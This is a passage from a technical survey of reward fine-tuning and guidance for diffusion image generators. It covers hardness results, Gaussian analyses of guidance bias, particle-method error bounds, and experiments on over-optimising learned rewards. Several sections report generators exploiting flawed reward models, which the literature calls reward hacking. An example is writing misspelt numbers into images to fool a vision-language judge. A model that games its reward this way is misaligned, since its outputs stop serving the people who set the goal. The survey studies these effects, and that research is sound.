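These theorems concern steering a pretrained model while it generates, but they also apply to tuning, because tuning a network and then sampling from it is itself an algorithm. If some tuning method always produced a sampler for the tilt in polynomial time, given the scores and the reward, it would solve PARTITION in polynomial time. Access to the network's weights or to the reward's gradient doesn't help, because in the hard examples both are short explicit formulas. The convergence theorem for PI-FT doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that β is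 large relative to the reward's curvature and that updates are exact at every possible noisy image.

The problem remains hard even if a small regret is allowed. In the PARTITION example, let q be the tilt and let p̂ be a generator that finds a solution with probability a. The objective J(p̂) is at most −(1 − a)(d + 5), while J(q) is at least −(d − 1) log 2. With d = 100, a generator that never finds a solution has a regret of at least 36. A method that guaranteed a regret of at most 5 would find a solution in at least about 30% of its samples, so drawing a few samples would solve PARTITION.

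The tuned generator may nevertheless be simple. If the only solutions are x* and −x*, a tiny network can sample from the tilt almost perfectly by outputting one or the other at random. Finding that network is still hard, so a proof that a good tuned network exists would not show that training can reach it. With prompts, a small network that works may not even exist. If the measurement y in the cryptographic example is the prompt, a single generator that works for most prompts must invert the one-way function on most inputs. No small network can do this if the function is hard to invert even after unlimited precomputation.

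How far these results apply to images is disputed. Xun, Gupta and Price, who all worked on the cryptographic proof, call its distribution "adversarial, bizarre" in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) and expect real images to be much better behaved. If they are right, the theorems describe artificial cases that may never arise in practical tuning.

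The other interpretation is based more on how simple the proofs' components are. The base distribution in the Ising and PARTITION arguments is among the simplest possible, and the rewards are quadratic. The difficulty comes from combining the two, and a neural reward model can express far more complicated preferences than a quadratic one.

The hardness theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every base model and every reward, but they do not imply that tuning Stable Diffusion on ImageReward will fail. A proof that tuning reaches the tilted distribution for real generators must therefore use some property of images or rewards that the hard examples lack.

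### Weaker goals with guarantees

One candidate for such a property is log-concavity near the true image. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, so it has a single peak or plateau. Xun and colleagues study posterior sampling when the density is log-concave in a region around the true image, and they assume a rough estimate x_0 of that image. For example, the density of points spread around a thin circular ring is far from log-concave as a whole, but it is nearly log-concave within a short stretch of the ring.

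Their algorithm first uses the diffusion model to draw a realistic image near x_0. It then applies Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds noise. The score of the posterior without noising is the pretrained score plus the gradient of the measurement term, so this stage avoids the noised posterior scores that make diffusion sampling hard here. The algorithm starts with an artificially blurred measurement and gradually sharpens it, so each distribution is close to the one before.

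This keeps the sampler in regions where the pretrained score is accurate. The theorem allows for score errors but requires their average fourth power to be small, which is a stronger condition than the bound on the average square in ordinary convergence theorems. Under these conditions, the running time is polynomial.

A rough estimate also makes sampling easy in a simplified version of the cryptographic example. An estimate within 1/3 of the true image identifies the hidden bits, so the sampler only has to draw from a Gaussian. Xun and colleagues suggest that posterior sampling may be hard only because finding the right region is hard. This is of limited help for fine-tuning, because a text prompt doesn't include a rough version of the picture people would like best.

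In *ReGuidance*, Karan, Shah and Chen (2025) try to improve both the reward and the realism of a candidate image from any other method, instead of trying to sample from the tilt. ReGuidance first runs the deterministic pretrained sampler backwards to find the starting noise that would produce the candidate. From that noise it runs diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a popular form of guidance that evaluates the reward at the predicted clean image. DPS alone does not sample from the tilt. For N(0, 1) data and the reward −x²/2, its deterministic version gives a variance of 0.37, compared with 0.5 under the tilt.

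The guarantees for ReGuidance cover mixtures of Gaussians. One theorem assumes a Gaussian at every corner of a large cube and a measurement that reveals some of the coordinates. With exact scores and strong guidance, the output is close to the starting candidate with its revealed coordinates corrected and the rest unchanged. A second theorem covers two Gaussians and a slightly modified algorithm. If the starting candidate already matches the measurement and is close enough to the right centre, the output is closer to that centre by a constant factor.

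Karan and colleagues interpret the second result as a gain in realism because the density is higher near the centre. This is doubtful in high dimensions. Samples from a standard Gaussian with 16,384 coordinates lie about 128 from its centre, so an image much closer to the centre than that has a higher density than a typical sample but does not resemble one.

Both results depend on the deterministic sampler. Karan and colleagues prove that a random version can start from a perfect candidate and still end away from every centre. The random sampler loses the information in its starting noise. This loss makes a memoryless sampler suitable for reaching the tilt by tuning, but it is harmful here because the starting noise carries the information about the candidate.

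They also tested ReGuidance on 100 ImageNet pictures with a large missing box. LPIPS measures perceptual distance from the original picture, and CMMD measures how far a set of images is from real ones, so lower is better for both. When applied to the output of DAPS, a strong restoration method, ReGuidance reduced LPIPS from 0.418 to 0.376 and CMMD from 1.103 to 0.628. The random version raised LPIPS to 0.470. On DPS output, ReGuidance improved LPIPS slightly, from 0.393 to 0.386, but worsened CMMD from 0.720 to 1.107, so the joint improvement proved for Gaussian mixtures did not always hold for photographs.

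## Exact calculations in Gaussian models

A guided sampler can concentrate its images around the highest rewards even when the reward is exactly right. This happens because the sampler approximates the tilted distribution poorly, though the result resembles the over-optimisation caused by a faulty reward model. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, calculate the effect in models simple enough for every quantity to have a formula. They call it reward hacking, although in their main example the true reward rises while the true objective J gets worse, because the sampler moves too far from the pretrained model.

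### The exact guidance term and its estimate

Write λ for 1/β and let time τ run from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished image). At a partly denoised image x, the exact guidance term is

G(x, τ) = ∇ log E[ exp(λ r(x_1)) | x_τ = x ],

where the average covers the final images x_1 that the pretrained sampler could make from x. It equals the gradient of the value function divided by β. Let g be the noise strength of the memoryless schedule. Adding g²G to the SDE sampler, or ½g²G to the ODE sampler, produces the tilted distribution.

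Nobody can compute this average for a real generator. Guidance methods usually draw k possible endings from x and use

Ĝ = ∇ log[ (1/k) Σ_i exp(λ r(x_1^(i))) ].

The gradient measures how each ending moves with x when the random numbers that generate the ending are held fixed. Each step draws fresh endings, so their randomness averages out as the steps become small. The bias remains because the expected log of a sample average differs from the log of the true average. With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and for a smooth reward the expected value of Ĝ is λ∇E[r(x_1) | x_τ = x]. One-sample guidance therefore follows the gradient of the expected future reward, the approximation whose accuracy Tang called unclear.

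### A single Gaussian

Let the pretrained distribution be N(μ, σ²) in one dimension, with reward −(x − a)². From x at time τ, the final image is Gaussian with a mean m(x) and variance

v = σ²(1 − τ)² / ((1 − τ)² + τ²σ²).

Writing m′ for the slope of m, a Gaussian integral gives

G = −2λ m′ (m(x) − a) / (1 + 2λv),

while the one-sample estimate averages −2λ m′ (m(x) − a). The estimate lacks the division by 1 + 2λv. It is therefore too strong until the very end, and the error is largest near the start, where the final image is most uncertain. In this model the estimate also equals λ times the gradient of the reward at the predicted clean image m(x), which is the term that DPS uses.

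The exact tilt moves the mean a fraction 2λσ²/(1 + 2λσ²) of the way from μ to a and multiplies the variance by 1/(1 + 2λσ²). Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the ODE sampler's equations for the one-sample estimate, which moves the mean a fraction

√(πλσ²) · exp(−λσ²) · erfi(√(λσ²)), with erfi(z) = (2/√π) ∫₀^z exp(s²) ds,

and multiplies the variance by exp(−2λσ²).

| λσ² | Mean moved, exact | Mean moved, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
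|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.424 | 0.667 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.076 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 1.205 | 0.111 | 0.0003 |

At λσ² = 1, the estimate moves the mean past *a*, the best possible image. As λσ² increases, the overshoot peaks at 1.28 near λσ² = 2.26 and then shrinks, while the variance keeps falling exponentially.

With μ = 0, σ = λ = 1 and a = 2, the average reward is −5 before guidance, −0.78 under the exact tilt and −0.16 with the one-sample estimate. The KL divergence from the pretrained model is 1.10 for the tilt and 2.88 for the estimate, so J is −1.88 for the tilt and −3.04 for the estimate. In the regret formula, the whole shortfall of 1.16 comes from failing to reach the target.

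The bias depends on the shape of the reward. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) shows that it is zero for a linear reward and a Gaussian base, with any number of samples, because the reward has the same gradient at every ending. For a quadratic reward that curves upwards, the calculation above gives guidance that is too weak.

Samplers that add less noise than the memoryless schedule have an initial-value bias in the opposite direction, which partly cancels this one. At λσ² = 1, if the starting noise explains 45% of the final image's variance, one-sample guidance reduces the variance to the correct value, one third of the original, but moves the mean only 0.50 of the way to a.

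### Why more samples help slowly

With k endings, Ĝ is a weighted average of their gradients, with larger weights on endings whose random noise fell towards a. This correctly weakens the guidance. But a weighted average of k standard Gaussian draws cannot exceed the largest draw, whose expected value is at most √(2 log k). Using k samples instead of one therefore changes the average guidance by at most 2λ|m′|√v · √(2 log k).

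Dandapanthula and Boffi track this difference along the whole path and prove that the final distributions for k samples and for one sample are within a constant times √(log k) of each other in ∞-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the furthest that any image must move when one distribution is rearranged into the other.

The error that needs correcting, by contrast, grows in proportion to the distance between m(x) and a. Suppose σ = λ = 1 and consider an average path near the start of sampling. If a is ten standard deviations from μ, matching the exact guidance would take at least 4.5 billion endings. If a is two standard deviations away, the bound is only three. The theorem is therefore informative mainly for distant targets. In a simulation with a about 3.5 standard deviations away, the one-sample estimate collapsed as predicted, and Dandapanthula and Boffi report that increasing k did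 not help.

### Choosing between separate modes

A second failure concerns how often each kind of image appears. Let the pretrained model be an equal mixture of N(−μ, σ²) and N(μ, σ²), with reward −R for negative numbers and 0 for the rest. The exact tilt gives the better side a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−λR)).

The estimate Ĝ is zero for every k because this reward is flat except at the jump. Guided samples therefore land on the better side half the time, the same as without guidance.

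Best-of-n sampling runs the guided sampler n times and keeps the sample with the highest reward. It fails only if all n samples land on the wrong side, so its success rate is 1 − 2^(−n). At λR = 2, the exact probability is 0.881. Best-of-3 gives 0.875 and best-of-4 gives 0.938, so best-of-n can also overshoot the tilt. It uses only the ranking of the rewards, so its result doesn't change when R does. At λR = 0.1, the exact probability is 0.525, but best-of-2 gives 0.75.

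The step reward is an extreme case. For a smooth reward, one-sample guidance pushes towards the better mode, but with the wrong strength. Suppose the reward is nearly constant within each mode, λR = 10, and the pretrained sampler would reach the better mode from the current state with probability p. The exact guidance is then 957 times the gradient of p when p = 0.001, and twice that gradient when p = 0.5. One-sample guidance is ten times the gradient in both cases, so it is far too weak when the better mode is unlikely and too strong when the two modes are about equally likely.

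The simulations are consistent with this. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump, guidance did favour the better mode. On a two-dimensional checkerboard with a bump-shaped reward, guidance concentrated the samples too little. Their total variance was 1.93 with one-sample guidance and 1.40 with eight-sample guidance, compared with 0.46 under the exact tilt.

A learned guidance function can handle rewards that are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail by predicting the probability that the finished image will pass. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict this probability from labelled images with noise added. The prediction varies smoothly with the noisy image, so its gradient can steer generation. Each labelled image supplies a training example at every noise level without running the generator. Another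 way of estimating the same function used five million evaluations of the generator's network to obtain 5,000 independent outcomes.

### Damping the reward

Since the one-sample estimate lacks a known factor, Dandapanthula and Boffi put it back by replacing λ with

λ_τ = λ / (1 + 2λv).

For σ = λ = 1, guidance starts at a third of its full strength, rises to half midway and reaches full strength at the end. This schedule restores the exact tilt for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and it needs no extra samples. No constant reduction in λ can restore it. For example, cutting λ to 0.44 moves the mean the correct fraction of the way, 0.667, but leaves 0.41 of the variance instead of 0.33. For images, nobody knows the right v, so σ becomes a setting to tune.

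Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on the image generator FLUX.1, with four images per condition. When the reward measured how blue the picture was, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance coloured the background and kept the fox orange. Another reward measured brightness in the top right corner, and ordinary guidance raised the brightness by removing a welder from the scene. With ImageReward, ordinary guidance left out an archaeologist's brush that the prompt mentioned, and damping restored it.

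These comparisons don't isolate the schedule's effect. With λ = 100 and σ = 0.1, the values used in the damped fox and welder runs, the formula gives a weight of about 33 throughout the first half of the path. The undamped runs used constant weights of 50 and 100, so weaker guidance may explain part of the improvement. The implementation also rescaled every gradient to unit length, but the Gaussian theory depends on guidance growing with distance from a.

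Another test asked for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The reward measured how likely Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, was to answer that the sign was clear. The table gives the average probability over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| One-sample guidance | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
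| Eight-sample guidance | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

With one sample, the guided images scored lower on the question that guidance was meant to satisfy. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe this as reward hacking, but it looks more like failed optimisation. At best-of-16, the differences between methods are within the reported uncertainties, and most of the gain comes from selection.

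### Error bounds for particle methods

Sequential Monte Carlo runs M copies of the sampler, called particles, side by side. At chosen noise levels, it uses the reward to weight each particle by how promising it looks, then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so promising particles multiply and others disappear. Because the weights depend on the reward's value and not on its slope, the method can choose between modes even with the step reward.

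*Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between the average of a function over the final particles and its average under the exact tilt of the data distribution. The function may grow as fast as the squared length of the image vector, so the result covers means and variances. The bound is a sum of five kinds of error.

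| Source | How the term scales | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of particles M | 1/√M | more particles |
| Starting noise | exponentially small in the noising time, if noising shrinks the image | longer noising |
| Step size h | √h | smaller steps |
| Learned score | proportional to its root-mean-square error | a better network |
| Approximate guidance | proportional to the error in the weights | better weights |

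Halving the particle error takes four times as many particles, and halving the discretisation error takes four times as many steps. Adding particles does not reduce the last four terms. On a four-component Gaussian mixture, Strasman and colleagues found that the error of a sampler with finitely many steps or a perturbed score fell as M grew, then levelled off.

The bound averages the score error over paths that start from the reweighted distributions. A small training error for the pretrained network doesn't guarantee that this average is small, for the same reason that convergence theorems don't carry over to tilted distributions. The bound also averages the error in the weights over the points that exact guidance would reach.

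Each term also has a "forgetting" factor, which shrinks as the number of remaining guided steps grows. In the mixture, perturbing a single step by the same amount did less damage when the step came earlier. In the proof, these factors follow from the assumptions that the learned score pulls distant points back towards the centre strongly enough and grows at most linearly. The weights must be positive and bounded, but may be arbitrarily close to zero. The data must have a smooth density that is positive everywhere, which excludes images confined to a thin surface.

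Strasman and colleagues give formulas for the constants but no values for an image generator. Since exact tilting is computationally hard in some cases, the constants cannot always be moderate. The theorem also permits many near-identical particles in a small batch. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, cite this collapse as a reason to avoid resampling. Their method predicts a clean image from each particle, picks the prediction with the highest reward and steers the other particles towards it. They show that this is the limit of sample-based guidance as λ → ∞, so it targets high reward rather than the tilt for a chosen β.

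### One-step estimates in fine-tuning

Some tuning methods use the same approximation in training. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the value function with the reward of a clean image predicted in one step. At each denoising step, its basic method maximises this reward minus β times the KL divergence from the pretrained step. Such estimates are common among the gradient-based methods that *Reward Score Matching* (Lee and colleagues) covers.

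In the Gaussian model, we can calculate what perfect training on this loss would produce. With a memoryless sampler and infinitely small steps, the tuned score would equal the pretrained score plus the average one-sample guidance. Solving the SDE sampler's equations then shows that the mean moves a fraction 1 − exp(−2λσ²) of the way to a, and the variance is multiplied by (1 − exp(−4λσ²))/(4λσ²). At λσ² = 1, the fraction is 0.865 and the multiplier is 0.245. With the same network, the ODE sampler would give the earlier values of 1.076 and 0.135. The bias therefore affects both samplers, but only the ODE sampler overshoots a.

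Kang and colleagues recognise that the one-step estimate is unreliable at high noise levels, so they multiply the reward by a discount that shrinks towards the noisy end of the path. This has a similar effect to damping. They also predict the clean image with a consistency model, a network trained to predict the ODE sampler's endpoint directly, and describe this as a more accurate posterior mean. In the Gaussian model, however, the endpoint and the posterior mean differ. From pure noise x, the average final image is μ for every x, while the ODE endpoint is μ + σx. Using the endpoint in the loss without a discount would give exactly the tilt for half the chosen β, with 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 0.667 and 0.333. Doubling β would correct this for a Gaussian, but there is no evidence that the same factor would work for photographs.

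This explanation doesn't cover every tuned generator that loses diversity. DDPO, DPOK and the GRPO methods score finished images, and Adjoint Matching starts from the reward's gradient at finished images, so none of them relies on a one-step prediction of the reward. If these methods collapse, the cause must be something else, such as a wrong reward, a weak penalty or incomplete training. Human judgements of the images would help distinguish the causes, because the biased estimate in the single-Gaussian example produces a higher true reward than the exact tilt, whereas over-optimising a faulty reward model lowers the true reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi leave damping in preference tuning to future work, along with an exact theory for other distributions and rewards.

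## Experiments on image generators

Image generators tuned on a learned reward over-optimise it. Researchers have shown this many times since 2023, usually by scoring the images with other reward models and less often by asking people to judge them.

The early evidence was mostly visual. Black and colleagues used DDPO to tune a generator to draw a given number of animals, with rewards based on a vision-language model's assessment. The generator learned to write a misspelt version of the number into the picture, which the vision-language model mistook for the correct number of animals. Fan and colleagues trained with and without DPOK's KL penalty and saw oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes without it. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Jena and colleagues found that tuning raised reward but reduced diversity. They lessened this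 loss of diversity by blending the pretrained and tuned scores during sampling.

### Flaws that reward models miss

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and tracked the rewards it was not trained on. Janus-Pro builds an image from discrete tokens instead of denoising it, so the results are more informative about reward models than about diffusion training. The rewards were HPS, which is fitted to human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO.

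Tuning on each reward mostly improved that reward's score and the scores of similar models. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and training began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes with the object in the middle, while scores for aesthetics and preference fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier, but the colours stayed unrealistic. All four settings produced structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

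To find out why no reward discouraged these errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. People had marked one image in each pair as clean and the other as flawed.

| Reward model | Scored the clean image higher | Tie | Scored the flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
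| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS performed at about chance level, and the aesthetics predictor scored the flawed image higher in most pairs. Grounding DINO and ORM were usually right when they scored the two images differently, but they gave most pairs equal scores. A tie does not push the generator towards flawed images, but it means that only the KL penalty discourages them.

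Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. They prompt the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and use the probability of "no" as an extra reward. They improved the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. They then used GPT-4o to evaluate the trained generators. For the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, HPS training alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and raised the aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.66 and lowered the aesthetic score to 0.58.

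For the smaller version, with 1 billion parameters, however, GPT-4o's realism score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 after HPS training, even though the tuned model's pictures contained the artefacts. GPT-4o may have failed to detect them, or the untuned model's pictures may have been even less realistic.

### Several rewards at once

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, look for the causes of over-optimisation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. They point out that the highest reward a good image can earn varies by prompt, while the usual loss, C − Σ w_k R_k, uses the same constant C for every prompt. They argue that this common target causes over-optimisation on some prompts. However, C does not affect the gradient of the loss, so it cannot have this effect. A more likely cause is that the loss keeps falling as the weighted rewards rise, with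 no point at which training would stop.

PG-OT provides a stopping point for training. It generates 50 images for each prompt and scores them with several reward models. It keeps the images that no other image matches or beats on every score, which form the Pareto frontier, and trains the generator to produce images with scores closer to theirs. The initial targets are therefore scores that the pretrained model has already reached for that prompt. A vision-language model also checks for early signs of collapse, removes the reward model responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. On 200 test cases of this task, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time.

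Ba and colleagues identify weak reward models as the second cause. CLIP predicted human choices with 60% accuracy, HPS with 73%, and two newer models called ICT and HP with 88% each. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. A developer's decision to continue or stop training would therefore have depended on whether they used ICT or HP as the independent check.

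Ten annotators preferred PG-OT's images to those from the untuned generator 76% of the time, to those from a model trained on a weighted sum of four rewards 80% of the time, and to those from a model trained on HP alone 61% of the time. Ba and colleagues drew 300 prompts for the study, but all seven published win rates are exact multiples of 1/93, so each may come from only 93 judgements. If so, the 95% interval for the comparison with HP alone is about 51% to 71%.

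### Training with and without a KL penalty

*Flow-GRPO* tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks: GenEval, in which an object detector checks counts, colours and positions; rendering requested text; and PickScore. *Flow-GRPO* adjusted the weight of the KL penalty to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95% and text accuracy from 59% to 92%, while four automatic measures of image quality hardly changed on a separate set of prompts. Without the penalty, the PickScore run kept its image quality but lost variety. According to the paper, using a penalty differs from stopping early because the penalised run can reach the same high reward with better images if it trains for longer.

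*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* tests this more systematically. It uses the same generator with a faster training method called RAM, and stops every run at the first checkpoint that reaches a target reward. It measures drift as a Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of image features with those of the pretrained model's images. Diversity is the average distance between the features of two images generated from the same prompt. The runs in the last three rows of the table add new penalties, called DFR, on the distribution of images.

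| Model | Drift at GenEval 0.95 | Diversity at GenEval 0.95 | Drift at text accuracy 0.96 | Diversity at text accuracy 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| *Flow-GRPO* | 114 | 0.155 | – | – |
| RAM, β = 1 | 133 | 0.163 | – | – |
| RAM, β = 2 | 117 | 0.170 | 219 | 0.128 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 113 | 0.184 | not reached | – |
| RAM, β = 4 | not reached | – | 138 | 0.185 |
| RAM, β = 5 | – | – | 137 | 0.192 |
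| DFR-MMD | 111 | 0.200 | 125 | 0.197 |
| DFR-FD | 111 | 0.199 | 121 | 0.213 |
| DFR-DS | 115 | 0.218 | 136 | 0.224 |

The penalty did more than delay the damage. In the text task, among runs stopped at the same reward, raising β from 2 to 5 cut the drift from 219 to 137 and raised diversity by half, though training took twice as long. But the useful range of β is narrow. At β = 4 on GenEval and β = 6 on text, at least one of the three runs never reached the target reward.

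The table also qualifies *Flow-GRPO*'s claim that diversity hardly fell. At a GenEval score of 0.95, the *Flow-GRPO* checkpoint was about half as diverse as the pretrained model on GenEval prompts and 31% less diverse on general prompts.

The optimum would probably not lose this much diversity. If the reward only separates correct images from incorrect ones, the tilted distribution keeps all the correct images in their original proportions, however small β is. Suppose 63% of the pretrained model's images were correct for every prompt. For the correct images alone to have a diversity of 0.155, the incorrect ones would have to be about 3.6 times as varied, or look very different as a group. It is therefore more likely that diversity fell because training did not reach the optimum. A small β makes this failure hard to correct, because a generator that repeats one correct image still achieves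 almost the maximum objective. At β = 0.001, a KL divergence of 20 lowers the objective by only 0.02, the same as two more incorrect images in every hundred.

Experiments with older generators also suggest that results depend heavily on the training algorithm. Kang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetics predictor and on HPSv2, a newer version of HPS. They varied the KL weight for their own method (SQDF), for DDPO, and for DRaFT, which sends the reward's gradient back through the sampler. SQDF mostly had the best combinations of reward, prompt alignment and diversity. If every method fully optimised the same penalised objective, their results would all lie on one curve. SQDF's discount on early steps changes its objective somewhat, but the gaps between the methods suggest that some stop far from their optimum.

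Kang and colleagues also tested learned rewards with a limited number of queries to the aesthetics predictor. With bootstrap uncertainty, SEIKO, the optimistic method, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80 but an ImageReward score of −1.69. The corresponding version of SQDF scored 7.87 on aesthetics and 1.14 on ImageReward, and its images were more than twice as diverse. The high aesthetic scores in SEIKO's original tests may therefore have come with a severe loss of prompt alignment.

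### Penalties on the distribution of images

The usual KL penalty acts on the denoising steps, so it controls the final images only indirectly. DFR keeps this penalty and adds another term, λR(p), where R measures either how far the image distribution p has moved from the pretrained model's or how little its images vary.

A policy-gradient method needs a reward for each image, but R is a property of the whole distribution. DFR therefore rewards each image by how much R would fall if the generator made slightly more images like it. If R is convex, the penalised problem has a single optimum, which satisfies

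p(x) = p_pre(x) · exp( [r(x) + λ r_R(x; p)] / β ) / Z,

where r_R is the extra reward. This has the form of a tilted distribution, except that p appears on both sides, so no one-step formula gives the answer. Training recomputes r_R from the current model's images as it goes.

For DFR-MMD, the extra reward for an image x is the average distance from x to the generator's current images minus the average distance from x to the pretrained model's images. Suppose the pretrained model makes zebras facing left and right equally often, and the distance between two images is 1 if the zebras face opposite ways and 0 if they face the same way. If the tuned model now makes 90% of them face left, the extra reward is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for a left-facing zebra and 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for a right-facing one. The extra reward falls to zero when the two directions are equally common again.

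DFR-DS rewards images only for differing from one another. It would push towards equal proportions even if the pretrained model made 90% of its zebras face left, so it can increase both diversity and drift. Consistent with this, DFR-DS had the highest diversity, while DFR-FD, which matches the mean and covariance of features, had the least drift in the text task. On general prompts, the DFR-DS model tuned for text was slightly more varied than the pretrained model (0.281 compared with 0.274).

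The gain over a well-chosen β is useful but incomplete. On GenEval, DFR-MMD and DFR-FD drift less than RAM at β = 3, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The best diversity at the 0.95 target is still 28% below the pretrained model's. The Fréchet distances are computed from only 64 images per prompt, and two samples of that size from the same generator would have a nonzero distance. The distances can therefore be used to compare methods, but not to measure absolute drift.

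### What people see

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides the clearest human evidence on reinforcement learning for image generators. It examines the public checkpoint that *Flow-GRPO* trained on GenEval, using 398 new prompts that resemble the benchmark's. The study compares one image from the tuned model with the best of 16 from the pretrained model, as chosen by a vision-language model. Three people supplied 6,371 labels without knowing which model had made each image. Two of them agreed on 98 of 100 images that both judged.

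People judged the tuned model's images correct more often than the pretrained model's, by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in another. On the images from the first check, a detector similar to the training reward measured a gap almost twice as large. It missed more correct images from the pretrained model than from the tuned one. A vision-language judge similar to the picker showed no gap.

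These numbers give the sum of the two reward-error terms in the regret formula. With best-of-16 as the comparison generator, that sum is the gap under the proxy minus the gap under the true reward, which is about five points here. The detector was not the one used in training, so switching detectors does not remove the error. However, the error exaggerated a real improvement and did not reverse it.

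The improvement from tuning depended strongly on the prompt. When a prompt specified a position, such as a dog to the left of a chair, a single image from the tuned model was correct 92% of the time. A person looking through eight images from the pretrained model found a correct one for only 52% of those prompts. For other prompts, looking through up to three images from the pretrained model was enough to match the tuned model. The tuned model also solved 20 prompts that the pretrained model failed in 128 tries. With 1,024 tries, the pretrained model solved half of these.

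If correct images have reward 1 and others 0, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct image by exp(1/β). Raising a prompt's success rate from one in 1,000 to nine in ten means increasing the odds about 9,000-fold, which requires a β of about 0.11. The KL divergence for that prompt is then 5.9, even if tuning changes nothing else.

### True reward as the KL divergence grows

Language-model researchers have measured the whole course of over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one reward model as the truth and trained on weaker models fitted to its judgements. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward gained by reinforcement learning followed

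R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

for constants a and b that depend on the reward model and its data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large, so the entire gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape for methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward.

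The true reward rises at first because a weak tilt increases it by approximately ρσ√(2 KL), where ρ is the correlation between the learned and true rewards on pretrained images and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. A little tuning therefore helps whenever ρ is positive. The true reward later falls because of images that were too rare before tuning to affect ρ much, so a good correlation on pretrained images does not show where the peak is. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the KL divergence at the peak must also depend on how many human comparisons went into the reward model. The penalties in the image experiments were set by trial and error, without using the number of comparisons.

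No comparable curve appears to exist for an image generator judged by people. Human studies, such as those by Bhatnagar and by Ba and colleagues, compare finished models, while studies that follow a training run, such as that by Kang and colleagues, rely on reward models.

The effect of the KL penalty remains partly unsettled. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward but brought no measurable gain in true reward. The image results are more favourable, but they compare drift and quality at a given *learned* reward, so they don't contradict that finding. In theory, a fixed β ends over-optimisation, because training stops changing the model once it reaches the tilted distribution. But that distribution may lie beyond the peak in true reward, and image researchers usually stop training long before they could find out. The penalty can reduce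 the damage at a given learned reward, but no experiment shows that it prevents over-optimisation when the reward model is wrong.

### Comparing the measurements with the theorems

The image experiments rarely, if ever, measure endpoint KL. As *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) notes, practitioners instead use the KL divergence of each step, and the sum is only an upper bound on endpoint KL. RAM's penalty is an even looser proxy, because it weights the steps by a rule of thumb and evaluates them on images with noise added rather than on the sampler's own paths.

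Success rates before and after tuning give a lower limit on the endpoint KL, by the same inequality that limits how common tuning can make a flaw. Raising GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% requires an average endpoint KL of at least 0.29, whatever the mix of prompts. The loss of diversity suggests that the true value could be far higher.

The values of β are hard to compare with those in convergence proofs. RAM's β multiplies a squared difference in velocity, and its reward is measured in standard deviations of its group, so a β of 3 there is not directly comparable to the 0.01 that Han and colleagues used in their tests. The two settings can be compared indirectly through the KL divergence. For a generator the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, the theorem for PI-FT allows a KL of 0.29 before the last step only if its parameter λ is about 0.98. At that λ, β must be more than 40 times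 what the curvature of the value functions alone would require. Nobody has shown that a real run meets this condition, and the very small penalties in much of the literature make it unlikely.

### What automatic evaluation leaves out

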